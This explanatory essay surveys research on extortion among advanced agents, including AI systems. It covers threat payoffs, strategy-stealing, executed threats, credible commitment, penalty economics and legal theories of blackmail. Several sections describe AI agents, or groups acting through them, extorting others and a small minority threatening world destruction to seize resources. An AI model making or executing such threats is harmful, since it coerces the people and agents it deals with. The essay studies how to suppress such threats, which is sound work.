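# Could advanced agents collectively enforce a ban on extortion?

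## What is extortion, and how could it decide whose values last?

Extortion means gaining something by threatening an act that the threatener would not otherwise want to carry out. Examples include protection rackets, kidnapping for ransom and ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Most legal systems treat extortion as a crime, and the prospect of prosecution is probably one reason it is fairly rare in ordinary life. Some philosophers and AI researchers have asked what would happen among powerful agents with no police above them. They worry about the damage such agents would do by carrying out threats. They also worry that extortion could gradually move resources from agents that care about many things to agents that care about few, until the agents whose values make them hardest to threaten control most resources. If the agents themselves could enforce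 a ban on extortion, they might prevent both. Defining what such a ban would forbid takes some care.

### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann, who writes about risks of suffering on a very large scale, gives a small example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and every dollar matters equally to them. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

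| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Alice has made a threat, meaning that she has declared an intention to harm a target unless it complies with a demand. The threat is extortion because pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If Bob refuses and she presses it anyway, the result is an executed threat, the worst outcome in the table for both of them. Bob therefore has some reason to doubt that she would press it after he refused. But he would lose $10,000 if she did, and paying her would cost him only $1,000. In a one-off encounter, paying has the lower expected cost if he thinks the chance that she will press the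 button is above one in ten.

Baumann points out that these payoffs have the same structure as ordinary bargaining. A payment leaves both Alice and Bob better off than if Bob loses everything, just as a sale leaves both parties better off than no sale. The difference lies in the baseline against which gains and losses are measured. Baumann tentatively suggests using what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. Trade makes both parties better off than this baseline, while extortion leaves the target worse off whether or not it gives in. If Alice's button instead opened a noisy workshop on her own land and earned her $500, she would press it even if Bob didn't exist, so paying her $1,000 not to press it would be a trade. But Alice could pretend to want a workshop, and Baumann concedes that the notion of a baseline is vague.

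If Bob strikes a good bargain, others also learn that he is worth trading with, whereas if he pays an extortionist, they learn that threatening him works, so giving in may cost him much more than $1,000.

Blackmail is a demand for payment in return for not doing something harmful but often lawful, typically revealing a secret. If Alice had no button but knew about Bob's affair, asking him for $1,000 to keep quiet would be blackmail.

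Deterrence uses threats to prevent a harm instead of extracting a gain. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, then pressing hers would cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000 in total (the example lets Bob go into debt). Whether that deters her depends on how likely she thinks he is to pay. Bob's counterthreat would also harm both of them if carried out, but most people would call it legitimate. Baumann thinks the reason is practical, since the average agent is worse off in a world with extortion and may well be better off in one with proportionate retaliation. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency passes the same test, although a pure egoist who would otherwise have walked past could call it extortion. A workable ban on extortion would therefore have to allow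 some threats, because enforcing it would require them.

### Which agents, and which values

Alice and Bob can stand for several kinds of future agent: AI systems with their own goals, humans and institutions that act through AI systems, or groups that keep different values for a very long time. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect the children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete biological humans at almost all work in the long run, but that leaves open whose values the machines will serve. An extortioner can also look for a way to threaten the children without matching the guard's skill.

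An optimistic default view about whose values will last rests on an assumption that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an AI with goals its makers did not intend could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy. That strategy would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian competing against a machine that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same ways and differ only at the end, when one makes happiness and the other makes paperclips. If this were right, an agent's values would not affect its success, and each group could expect to keep roughly its starting share.

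Christiano also lists ways in which the assumption could fail, and two of them involve threats. One is human fragility. People need working bodies and a habitable planet, and a machine that has no use for either can threaten both. (Machines need electricity and hardware, so the vulnerability may not all be on one side.)

The other is value-sensitive bargaining. Suppose that agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy the world unless everyone agrees to give them half. The majority would give up 49 of its 99 percentage points to avoid losing them all, while the minority risks only its single point for a chance at 49 more. The majority could make the same threat, but it would be less effective because the minority has very little to lose.

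In the comments under Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai objected that people use the phrase for two different claims: that humans could capture a similar amount of influence, and that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. The distinction matters for extortion because a group might refuse every demand and keep its whole share of influence, but still have others carry out threats against the things it cares about most.

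### How threats could select among values

Selection pressure is a steady tendency for agents with some values to gain resources or numbers relative to others. Extortion would create this pressure if agents' values affected their extortability, meaning how much they can be made to give up by threats against what they value. Values plausibly do affect it. An agent that cares about little beyond its own resources has few things to threaten, and it can put its defences around them. This defence isn't available to an agent that cares about suffering wherever it occurs, because a threatener can cause suffering within the threatener's own territory. Each time the caring agent gives in, it has less and the threatener has more resources for further threats. At an illustrative loss of 1% of its holdings per round, the caring agent would have about 37% left after a hundred rounds.

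Carlsmith lists several other handicaps of this sort. Some agents have scruples about lying and stealing, some have frail biological humans to protect, and others might face rivals with "locust-like" values, which aim only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith contrasts these handicaps with arms races, where all parties would prefer to stop and can in principle agree to do so. Agreement helps much less against an agent that gets what it wants from the contest itself. Extortion seems to fall between the two. Carrying out threats wastes resources on both sides, so agents that could end up as either threatener or target share an interest in fewer threats. But as Baumann notes, an agent confident of always being the threatener may have no such interest.

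Selection of this kind is not inevitable. A threatener gains nothing from agents that never give in. And if several powerful agents share a value, a threat against it harms all of them and they may retaliate together, which could make widely shared values fairly safe. Unusual values would be more exposed, because other agents don't care when a threatener attacks them. Baumann therefore sees particular merit in a general disapproval of extortion itself, in addition to disapproval of the specific harm threatened.

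### What executed threats could cost

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give the fullest recent account of the stakes in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. They ask whether the future could come close to the best possible one if only a minority of people aim at what is good. Their main hope is moral trade, in which groups with different values exchange what they care about less for what they care about more. For instance, most people might be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and let a small group of utilitarians take the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

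Threats undermine this hope. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version of the story, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Alice could also threaten to withhold something good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less worrying because she can generally get more leverage with the same resources by threatening a specific harm.

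A footnote to the essay, in Forethought's *Better Futures* collection, gives an example in which executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If bads and goods weigh equally, even the worst threats lower the value of the future by only 2 percentage points, because those resources produce one point of harm instead of one point of good. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the same 1% produces 100 units of harm, while the remaining resources produce at most 99 units of good, so the future has negative value overall.

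Much therefore depends on whether bads outweigh goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why they might. Some moral views give more weight to suffering. On others, value has an upper limit but no lower one, and goods cannot cancel out bads. It may also be an empirical fact that a given quantity of resources can produce far more misery than happiness. The views least sensitive to executed threats are those on which value has an upper limit, goods can offset bads, and bads do not weigh especially heavily. On these views, a future with a modest amount of executed threats could still be mostly great. Most of the other views they consider are sensitive to such threats, and they conclude that preventing them deserves serious effort, even if that means giving up other things of value.

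The 1% is assumed for the sake of argument, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth. They add that little has been published on the subject, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely.

Their other argument applies even if no threat is carried out. People with the correct moral view, whatever it is, may be less willing than others to make threats. They would then pay when threatened but collect nothing from threats of their own, and could lose most of their resources. A record without executed threats would therefore be weak evidence of safety, since threats go unexecuted both when nobody makes them and when the targets always pay. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt whether a legal system against such threats would be stable.

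### Commitment helps contracts and threats alike

Much of the trouble between Alice and Bob comes from doubt about what the other will do, so better technology might help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why it would help both sides. An agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that backing out becomes impossible or against its interests. The commitment is credible when others believe it. AI systems may be unusually good at making credible commitments. For example, a system could credibly commit to erase private information after using it, which is a commitment no human can credibly make. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad", and so permit trades that distrust now prevents.

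An extortioner benefits from being able to commit credibly to both a threat and a promise. Alice needs Bob to believe that she will press the button if he refuses, and also that she will leave it alone if he pays, since otherwise his $1,000 buys him nothing. Hammond and colleagues observe that a ransomware attack becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data after payment. Their example of a credible threat is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as "Dead Hand", which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. It was meant as a deterrent, but it had the weakness of all such devices, which is that the threat is most credible when no human can call it off, and then no human can correct a false alarm either.

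Targets can commit themselves too. Bob could bind himself never to pay, and if Alice knew this before she spoke, she would have no reason to threaten him. But Alice could bind herself first. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly, and finds it just as plausible that the target gives in to a verified threat as that the threatener gives up when faced with a verified refusal. If both bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, Bob refuses to pay and Alice presses the button.

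### Ways to suppress threats

The available remedies act on different parts of the exchange. Penalties leave Alice worse off for extorting Bob, whether Bob or a third party (an agent she has not harmed) imposes them. Reputation can do the same if agents that know her as an extortioner refuse to trade with her. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that each agent's record follows it. They admit that an extortioner could use its record to build a reputation for ruthlessness, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying out its threats and escape punishment for them.

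Other measures reduce what Alice can hope to gain. Bob can adopt a policy of refusal, or he can be bound by a payment ban, a rule that forbids targets from meeting an extortioner's demands. He can hold his wealth in forms that are useless to her, such as knowledge. He can also take on a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what he, or whoever he acts for, really cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on large language models.

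The remaining options require many agents to act together. Potential victims can form a coalition and pledge to retaliate on each other's behalf. Baumann describes such efforts as a public goods problem because nearly everyone benefits when threats become less profitable, but each would prefer that others do the work. The most vulnerable agents have the most reason to contribute. A central authority strong enough to impose rules on every other agent in its reach could make them all contribute. Carlsmith believes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition between values, but finds the power needed to impose it frightening, since whoever held it could also use it to build a tyranny or halt growth and learning.

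## When does a penalty make a threat unprofitable?

A penalty makes Alice's threat unprofitable if it costs her more, on average, than she expects to gain from threatening Bob. Her expected gain depends on how likely he is to pay. Call that chance p and her demand D, so that she collects pD on average. With probability 1 − p Bob refuses, and pressing the button costs her c, which takes off (1 − p)c. Suppose also that someone punishes her with probability q, and that the penalty costs her F. This takes off a further qF. Her expected gain is therefore

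pD − (1 − p)c − qF

and the threat is worth making only if the total is above zero. The formula assumes that Alice always presses the button when Bob refuses. It also assumes that her chance of punishment is the same whether or not he pays, and that only the average result matters to her.

In the original example, D is $1,000 and c is $500. Without a penalty, Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses, so the threat is profitable if p exceeds one third. If p is 0.8, she expects to get $800 from Bob and lose $100 by pressing the button, so the expected penalty must exceed $700 to deter her. If Bob is certain to pay, the expected penalty must exceed $1,000, which means a fine of more than $2,000 if she has an even chance of being punished.

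| Chance that Bob pays | Alice's expected gain without a penalty | Fine that deters her if q is 50% | Fine that deters her if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $0 | none | none |
| 50% | $250 | over $500 | over $5,000 |
| 80% | $700 | over $1,400 | over $14,000 |
| 100% | $1,000 | over $2,000 | over $20,000 |

Alice couldn't pay some of the fines in the last column, because she owns only $10,000, or $11,000 after Bob pays her. If he is certain to pay, even taking everything she has will deter her only if q is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

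Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what a threatener can gain with what it can lose. Alice could gain $1,000 or lose $500, so her ratio of gain to loss is 2. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if this ratio is above 1, which means that the threat breaks even when the target pays less than half the time. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the ratio would be 0.2, and she would need Bob to pay more than five times in six to profit. Baumann's real-world example is the cold war, in which neither side could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear strike because the other could strike back.

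The size of the demand also matters, because it affects p. Bob might hand over $10 without much thought, but paying $9,000 would be nearly as bad for him as having the button pressed.

### Refusal, secrecy and bluffing

Refusal and punishment reinforce each other. Each ten-percentage-point fall in the chance that Bob pays lowers Alice's expected gain by $150, because she loses a tenth of the $1,000 payment and bears another tenth of the $500 cost. If half of all targets refuse, an expected penalty of just over $250 is enough to stop her, compared with just over $1,000 if everyone paid. An expected penalty of $400 raises the chance of payment she needs to break even from 33% to 60%.

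Secrecy weakens this effect by lowering q. A quiet payment may leave no sign that anything happened, and a target of blackmail has his own reason to stay silent, because reporting the blackmailer could expose the secret he paid to protect. An executed threat is usually harder to hide. Suppose the authorities discover 10% of the threats that targets pay off and 60% of those that targets refuse, and the fine is $2,000. If Bob pays 80% of the time, Alice's expected penalty is $400 and she still comes out $300 ahead. If he pays half the time, her expected penalty rises to $700 and she expects to lose $450. Refusal has then hurt her twice, by making payment rarer and punishment likelier. (This is one attraction of a payment ban, although a ban also gives targets who do pay a further reason to hide it.)

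The assumption that Alice always carries out a refused threat is harder to defend. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, model a threatener who cannot commit to acting after a refusal or to holding back after a payment, and who can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would leave her worse off, she extracts nothing, because the target can foresee that she will back down. On this account, Alice could never extort Bob, even without a law against it. But extortioners do get paid, so something must make their threats believable, such as a reputation, a commitment device or the target's uncertainty about how much carrying out the threat would hurt the extortioner.

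If Alice could get away with bluffing, the (1 − p)c term would disappear, and without a penalty any chance of payment would make the threat worthwhile. Bob would have less reason to pay a known bluffer, but he might not know that she was one. This is a reason to punish the threat itself, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a target might do, instead of waiting to see whether she carries it out.

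### Certainty and severity

The reasoning so far is a special case of the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Better opportunities for honest trade can therefore reduce the penalty needed to deter a threat. If Alice could earn $300 from honest trade with the effort and goodwill that a threat would use up, the expected penalty that deters her at p = 0.8 falls from $700 to $400.

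In the simple formula, a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine deters as well as a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine. Catching and convicting offenders takes police, judges and juries, while increasing a fine costs very little. The cheapest policy therefore seems to be to convict very few offenders and punish them very harshly. Becker thinks this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

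One problem with this policy is that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is extreme. Another is that people who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty, while people who like it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker cites early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. This would suggest that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. Baumann, by contrast, says the criminal law deters extortion reasonably well because most people are averse to risk. Both could be right if people who dislike risk mostly stay out of crime. An artificial agent's attitude to risk is much less clear.

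A high rate of punishment also fails to deter threats if honest traders are punished just as often. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because being innocent then protects people less. Suppose Alice would face a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine if she made a threat and a 10% chance if she only traded honestly. Making the threat would then raise her expected fine by $800, from $200 to $1,000. Mistaken punishment seems especially likely with extortion, since a bystander may find it hard to tell whether Alice really wants a noisy workshop or is only pretending to.

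How much enforcement is worth paying for depends on the harm it prevents. Bob's $1,000 is a transfer, not a loss to society as a whole, but extortion can cause other losses. Becker argues that, in theft and fraud, competing criminals use up time and equipment and bear risks that are together worth roughly as much as they take. Shavell (1993), in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality*, adds a harm that involves no payment. Without a law against blackmail, some people would presumably give up lawful but embarrassing activities for fear of having to buy someone's silence. Shavell also covers robbery, threats of future injury, and lawful threats, such as a customer's threat to leave unless the price comes down.

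Even so, Becker does not recommend stamping out every offence. The aim in Becker's model is to minimise the combined cost of crime, enforcement and punishment, and past some point catching one more offender costs more than it saves. More harmful offences justify both a higher chance of conviction and a harsher sentence. (Among agents with no common government, it is a further problem who would bear these costs.)

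### When harsh penalties make execution more likely

If the penalty for threatening is very severe, the threatener has little more to lose by carrying out the threat. Economists use the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra deterrent against the worse of two crimes. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000.

Once Bob has refused, Alice can no longer avoid the risk of a fine for threatening him. If executing the threat carries no extra fine, only the $500 cost of pressing the button deters her, and even that may not be enough if pressing it destroys evidence. Suppose she has a 50% chance of paying a $2,000 fine if she leaves Bob alone, but only a 20% chance if she presses the button. Pressing it then saves her $600 in expected fines and costs her $500, so the law has given her a reason to execute a threat she would otherwise have abandoned.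 The fine for an executed threat would have to exceed $2,500 to remove that reason.

Kidnappers can face this kind of choice, because a hostage they release can testify against them. In *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015) compared changes in Italy's penalties for kidnapping and murder between 1960 and 2012 with the number of kidnappings that ended in a death. Deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, bringing it closer to the penalty for murder. The trend reversed when Italy later increased the penalties for murder.

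The reversal makes coincidence less likely than it would be after a single change in the law, but the evidence still comes from one country and a small number of reforms. The kidnappers, their methods and the police could all have changed over five decades, and those changes are hard to separate from the effect of a national law. A higher death rate per kidnapping also doesn't show that the harsher penalty did harm overall, because the penalty could also reduce the number of kidnappings. In a hypothetical case where it cut kidnappings from 100 to 40 but doubled the share that ended in death from 5% to 10%, deaths would fall from five to four.

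Levmore and Porat (2017), in *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, argue that the gap between the penalties for making a threat and for executing it also affects the victim. If the penalty for executing it is much heavier, victims can see that the offender has a lot to lose by going through with it, so more of them refuse and threats become less profitable. A small gap has the opposite effect, because victims tend to give in when they think the offender has nothing left to lose. But penalties have a practical ceiling, so a wide gap may require a fairly mild penalty for the threat itself, which weakens direct deterrence.

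Levmore and Porat also suggest a low penalty for repeating a threat after the victim has submitted. A victim who pays is relying on the offender's implicit promise to stop. The low penalty is meant to make victims stop believing that promise, so that they don't pay the first time. Levmore and Porat say the idea needs caution, and one obvious danger is that people who pay anyway will face repeated demands.

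These effects on victims assume that the offender can still change course. If Alice has irrevocably bound herself to press the button unless Bob pays, a heavier penalty for pressing it will no longer make him doubt that she will. It can still deter her from binding herself, but only if she thinks there is a fair chance that he will refuse. If she is certain that he will pay, she expects never to face that penalty, and only the penalty for threatening can deter her.

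### Threateners that penalties may not deter

Some threateners have very little to lose. Becker notes that people who could earn less outside prison lose less by being imprisoned. Christiano describes a much more extreme case, in which a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets another 49 percentage points. If the group cares only about its own share, the threat is worthwhile whenever the chance of payment exceeds 2%. Confiscating its original 1% with certainty would raise that threshold only to about 2.04%. To deter the group, a penalty would have to take back the 49 points as well, but by then the group would hold half of the world's resources. Baumann therefore suggests that it could be valuable to make sure all future agents are "vulnerable" enough to have something to lose.

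Other threateners do not mind the destruction. If Alice loses nothing by pressing the button and faces no penalty, the threat is profitable even if only one victim in a thousand pays. If she would enjoy pressing it as much as receiving $500, she gains even if Bob never pays, and the expected penalty must exceed $500 to stop her. This is not strictly extortion, because she wants to do the harm anyway. Shavell and Spier find that when a threatener benefits from carrying out the threat and the game has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries it out. Refusing to pay does not protect Bob in that case, so he needs a penalty large enough to deter the harm itself.

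The most worrying case may be an agent that makes a single, enormous threat. Stigler observes that repeat offenders are likely to get caught eventually. At a 10% risk per offence, someone who commits ten offences has a 65% chance of being convicted at least once. Criminals therefore have an incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums. If the fine is always $20,000 and the risk 10%, a wealthy extortioner who is sure of payment loses $1,000 on average by demanding $1,000, but gains $8,000 by demanding $10,000. Making the fine grow with the demand works only up to a point, because at a 10% risk the fine would have to be more than ten times the demand, and no one could pay that if the demand were for half the world.

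Stigler expects societies to work harder to guard against larger crimes and pursue the people who commit them, which should raise q for a vast threat. But q could fall sharply once the threatener has won, since it may then be too powerful for anyone to punish. Stigler treats punishment as only one form of prevention, and for threats on this scale, stopping anyone from building the button is probably more promising than fining them for using it.

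## Why is blackmail wrong if its parts are allowed?

Lawmakers have to decide which threats to punish, and blackmail makes this hard. If Alice knows that Bob is having an affair, she can legally tell his wife, and she can also ask Bob for $1,000. But in most countries she commits a crime if she offers to keep quiet in return for the money. Lawyers and philosophers call this the paradox of blackmail.

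Ordinary extortion raises no such puzzle. Alice has no right to press a button that destroys Bob's money, so she has no right to charge him for not pressing it. *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting* (Katz, 1993) explains that an offer gives a person more options, whereas a robber takes away the chance to go on living, which already belongs to the victim, and then sells it back. Blackmail seems different because Bob never had a right to Alice's silence.

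English law avoided this problem for a long time. *Blackmail*, an economic analysis that Ginsburg and Shechtman wrote in 1979 and published in 1993, traces the history. Between 1757 and 1827 the crime covered threats to kill, to burn property or to accuse someone of an infamous crime. All of these involved something unlawful, since it was illegal both to make a malicious accusation and to hide a real felony. In 1827 Parliament extended the crime to written demands made with menaces and "without any reasonable or probable cause", and judges had to work out which lawful acts people could threaten. A motor trade association, for example, kept a lawful blacklist of dealers who broke its fixed prices. In 1926 a court held that one of its officials had committed a crime by offering a garage the choice of paying £250 or being blacklisted. Judges in another court soon doubted this reasoning, and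 in 1937 the House of Lords decided that such a demand was lawful if it served a real business interest and was not merely a way to get money.

Banning blackmail while allowing its parts is not strictly a contradiction. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, points out that a right to do something need not include a right to threaten or sell it. For example, people may vote as they like but may not sell their votes. Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, argues that the real conflict is between a strong intuition that blackmail should be a crime and equally strong arguments that it shouldn't.

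Katz adds that blackmail doesn't have to involve a secret. Suppose Alice also leads the union at Bob's factory, and one of his lorries has wrecked her fence.

| Alice threatens to | unless Bob | Usual legal answer |
|---|---|---|
| tell his wife about the affair | pays her $1,000 | crime |
| call a strike | pays her $10,000 privately | crime |
| call a strike | raises the workers' wages | lawful |
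| sue him over the fence | pays for the repair | lawful |

These answers roughly follow the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws. Its list of criminal threats includes threatening to call a strike for private gain, but its drafters gave a threat to sue as an example of one that the law should not criminalize.

### Whose leverage is it?

In 1984 the legal scholar James Lindgren argued that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. Alice can put pressure on Bob only because his wife would want to know about the affair and might act on it. If he pays, Alice gets the money and his wife gets neither money nor information. A union leader who takes $10,000 to call off a strike likewise uses the workers' leverage for herself, while one who demands higher wages uses it on their behalf. The claim over the fence is Alice's own, so she may settle it. Lindgren's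 account therefore fits the law in all four rows of the table.

It is much less clear why using someone else's leverage should be a crime. In *Blackmail*, a critical survey of the debate, Berman (2011) asks why Alice may waste the wife's leverage by keeping quiet for nothing if she may not sell it. Lindgren has conceded that the theory's moral basis is obscure. Berman gives a counterexample in which Nazis threaten to march through Skokie, an American town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them to stay away. This looks like blackmail, but the marchers are using only their own right to march. One could reply that they are bargaining with the public's interest in seeing the march. Berman finds this forced, because the public is not entitled to have the Nazis march.

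### Would Bob be better off without Alice?

The philosopher Robert Nozick called blackmail an "unproductive exchange". In Gordon's reading, an exchange is unproductive if it meets three conditions. Bob would be better off if Alice had nothing to do with him. He would be no worse off if she could not sell her silence, because she would then have had no reason to look for his secret or threaten to reveal it. And he has done nothing to her that would make him deserve the harm. Nozick's example is a neighbour with a plan to build on his own land. He may charge for giving up a building he wants, but if he drew up the plan only to be paid to drop it, the buyer gets relief from a danger that would not otherwise have existed. Alice's real and pretended workshops differ in the same way.

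The private strike demand fails this test, since Alice would call the strike only to make Bob pay her to call it off. The threat to sue passes, because Bob owes her for the fence and she would want the money even if he refused to settle. A wage strike is harder to defend, because the workers lose pay by striking and would rather not do it, so they too seem to threaten it only to get a better deal. The best defence is probably that Bob gains overall from dealing with them, because he needs their labour.

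Berman describes a man who leaves his mistress, who then decides to tell his wife about the affair. Before she does, a firm of professional blackmailers buys her love letters and sells them to him. He is better off than he would have been without the firm, yet most people would still call its demand blackmail. Nozick knew of such complications and said that a definition exact enough to exclude them was not worth the effort.

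Other unproductive exchanges are innocent. Berman imagines someone who buys $16 of biscuits from a colleague's daughter only to avoid looking mean. The buyer would have preferred never to hear about the biscuits, but nobody thinks the colleague should go to prison. Berman suspects that Nozick never meant the test to show what the state may punish. Nozick may instead have meant it as a way to calculate how much compensation people deserve when the state stops them from doing something risky.

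### The cost of digging up dirt

Economists make the more practical objection that blackmail wastes money. Ginsburg and Shechtman imagine a blackmailer who spends $200 uncovering a secret and collects $300 for hiding it again. The blackmailer gains $100 and the target loses $300, so together they are $200 worse off, and nobody else gains. Ronald Coase later endorsed this argument.

The argument allows some sales of silence. If a newspaper would pay $200 for the story, Ginsburg and Shechtman would let the investigator charge the target up to $200 to suppress it, because that price encourages no extra digging. They would also let a neighbour who wants privacy charge for keeping her fence low, but not for leaving off extra height that is of no use to her. If she could charge for that, she might have to build the useless part to show that she was serious, and then take it down again. Their general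 rule would outlaw threatening a lawful act if the act would use up resources and give the threatener nothing except the satisfaction of spite or a reputation for carrying out threats.

The rule permits Alice's suit over the fence because the suit would bring her money. Ginsburg and Shechtman object to the private strike demand for a separate reason, which is that the leader is offering to betray her duty to her members. Applied strictly, their rule might also forbid a strike for wages, since strikers lose pay and gain only if the employer gives in.

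Waste does little to explain why blackmail is wrong when Alice learned the secret by accident. Ginsburg and Shechtman reply that she would still have to spend something to expose Bob, which would make sense only as an investment in future blackmail. Berman thinks this reply fails. Posting a photograph costs almost nothing, as Shavell noted, and a reputation for carrying out threats is also valuable in honest business. Shavell's own argument, that people would give up harmless activities for fear of blackmail, applies to accidental discoveries too. But it gives no reason to protect secrets about behaviour that society wants to discourage.

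Blackmail might sometimes do good by discouraging the behaviour that people are blackmailed over. In 1975 William Landes and Richard Posner considered whether criminals' fear of blackmail could reduce crime, which would make blackmailers a kind of private police. Posner later examined seven types of secret and found none for which allowing blackmail would clearly do more good than harm. He admitted that the argument was inconclusive for undetected crimes and for disreputable acts that no enforced law forbids, but still preferred to keep the ban because changing a law takes political effort. Berman replies that this might be a reason not to campaign for repeal, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with blackmail.

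Richard Epstein was more worried that legal blackmail would encourage other crimes. He imagined a company called Blackmail, Inc. that advertised for secrets, hinted that its targets should find the money somehow, and coached them to deceive the people around them. Berman answers with the example of a man blackmailed for wetting the bed. The man defrauds nobody by keeping his secret, but most people would think he especially deserves protection. Jewellers give similar hints when they encourage young men to spend more than they have, and a few of those men presumably steal. Epstein's argument has little to do with strikes, and a lawful suit over a fence could also leave a defendant desperate for money.

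Even if blackmail is wasteful, prison may not be the best remedy. Joseph Isenbergh argued that courts need only refuse to enforce contracts for silence. Bob would then have little assurance that Alice would keep quiet, and so little reason to pay her. Making blackmail a crime gives him some assurance, because once Alice has taken the money she risks prison if the story comes out, so she can charge more for her promise. Fernando Gómez and Juan-José Ganuza replied that a professional blackmailer could rely on a reputation for keeping quiet, so blackmail might survive without help from the courts. Berman considers the results of their model equivocal, which leaves the economic case for punishing blackmail uncertain.

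### Lasting domination

Telling Bob's wife about the affair would hurt him once, but if he pays Alice to keep quiet, she still knows about it and can ask for more next month. George Fletcher thought preventing this kind of lasting domination was a central purpose of the criminal law, and called blackmail a "paradigm" of crime rather than an anomaly.

Berman's counterexample is a nominee for a judgeship who once smoked marijuana. The day before the vote, a blackmailer demands $10,000 to keep this quiet. The nominee won't care who knows after the vote, so he can pay without fear of a second demand. The threat still seems wrong and is still a crime. Domination is also too common to be a crime in itself, since parents dominate children and prison guards dominate inmates. When a critic objected that blackmail must therefore be wrong for some other reason, Fletcher replied that it was wrong for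 many reasons, including coercion, exploitation and unfair trading in other people's leverage. But the other theorists disagree about whether blackmail is coercive or unfair.

The possibility of repeated demands also doesn't distinguish the two strikes, since Alice could ask for another private payment every month and the union could ask for higher wages every year. The suit is easier to distinguish, because a proper settlement ends it. But if revealing a secret and threatening to reveal it are both wrong, Fletcher's point about repeated demands is a good reason to punish the threat more severely.

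### Is the threatened act really innocent?

Joel Feinberg argued that a consistent legal code could punish a threat only if the threatened act was itself unlawful. Many blackmailers would still be guilty, because an act can be unlawful without being a crime. Feinberg thought, for example, that a man should be able to sue for invasion of privacy if someone revealed his homosexuality against his will. But a person who learns about an affair often has no duty either to reveal it or to hide it, so Feinberg concluded that Alice should be free to sell Bob her silence. The account handles the other cases better, since a union leader presumably has a duty not to betray her members, and Alice is entitled to sue over her fence.

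Michael Gorr found Feinberg's conclusion about affairs "astonishing" and tried to avoid it by arguing that Alice either ought to tell Bob's wife or ought not to. If she ought to, she is wrong to offer her silence for sale, and if she ought not to, she is wrong to threaten to speak. On his view, the law leaves the choice to her only because outsiders can't tell which is true. Feinberg had already answered a similar argument by saying that Alice might be morally free to do either. Berman objects that if Alice honestly couldn't work out what she should do, it would not seem wrong for her to flip a coin, and that Gorr gives no reason why deciding by whether Bob will pay would be worse.

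In Berman's own theory, whether it is wrong to tell Bob's wife depends on what Alice believes. Alice does nothing wrong if she has thought the matter through and honestly believes that the wife should know. She wrongs Bob if she hurts him without any such belief. Her demand for money is evidence about which of these is true, because a person who had gone to the trouble of working out that the wife should know would be unlikely to hide the truth for $1,000. Alice is therefore probably threatening to wrong Bob, and threatening to wrong someone is itself wrong. (An earlier version of the theory, from 1998, relied on her motives instead of her beliefs.)

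This explains the strike cases well. A leader who would cancel a strike in exchange for $10,000 for herself probably doesn't believe the members need the strike. Demanding higher wages isn't evidence of bad faith, because higher wages are the purpose of the strike. The same is true of asking for the cost of the repair before suing.

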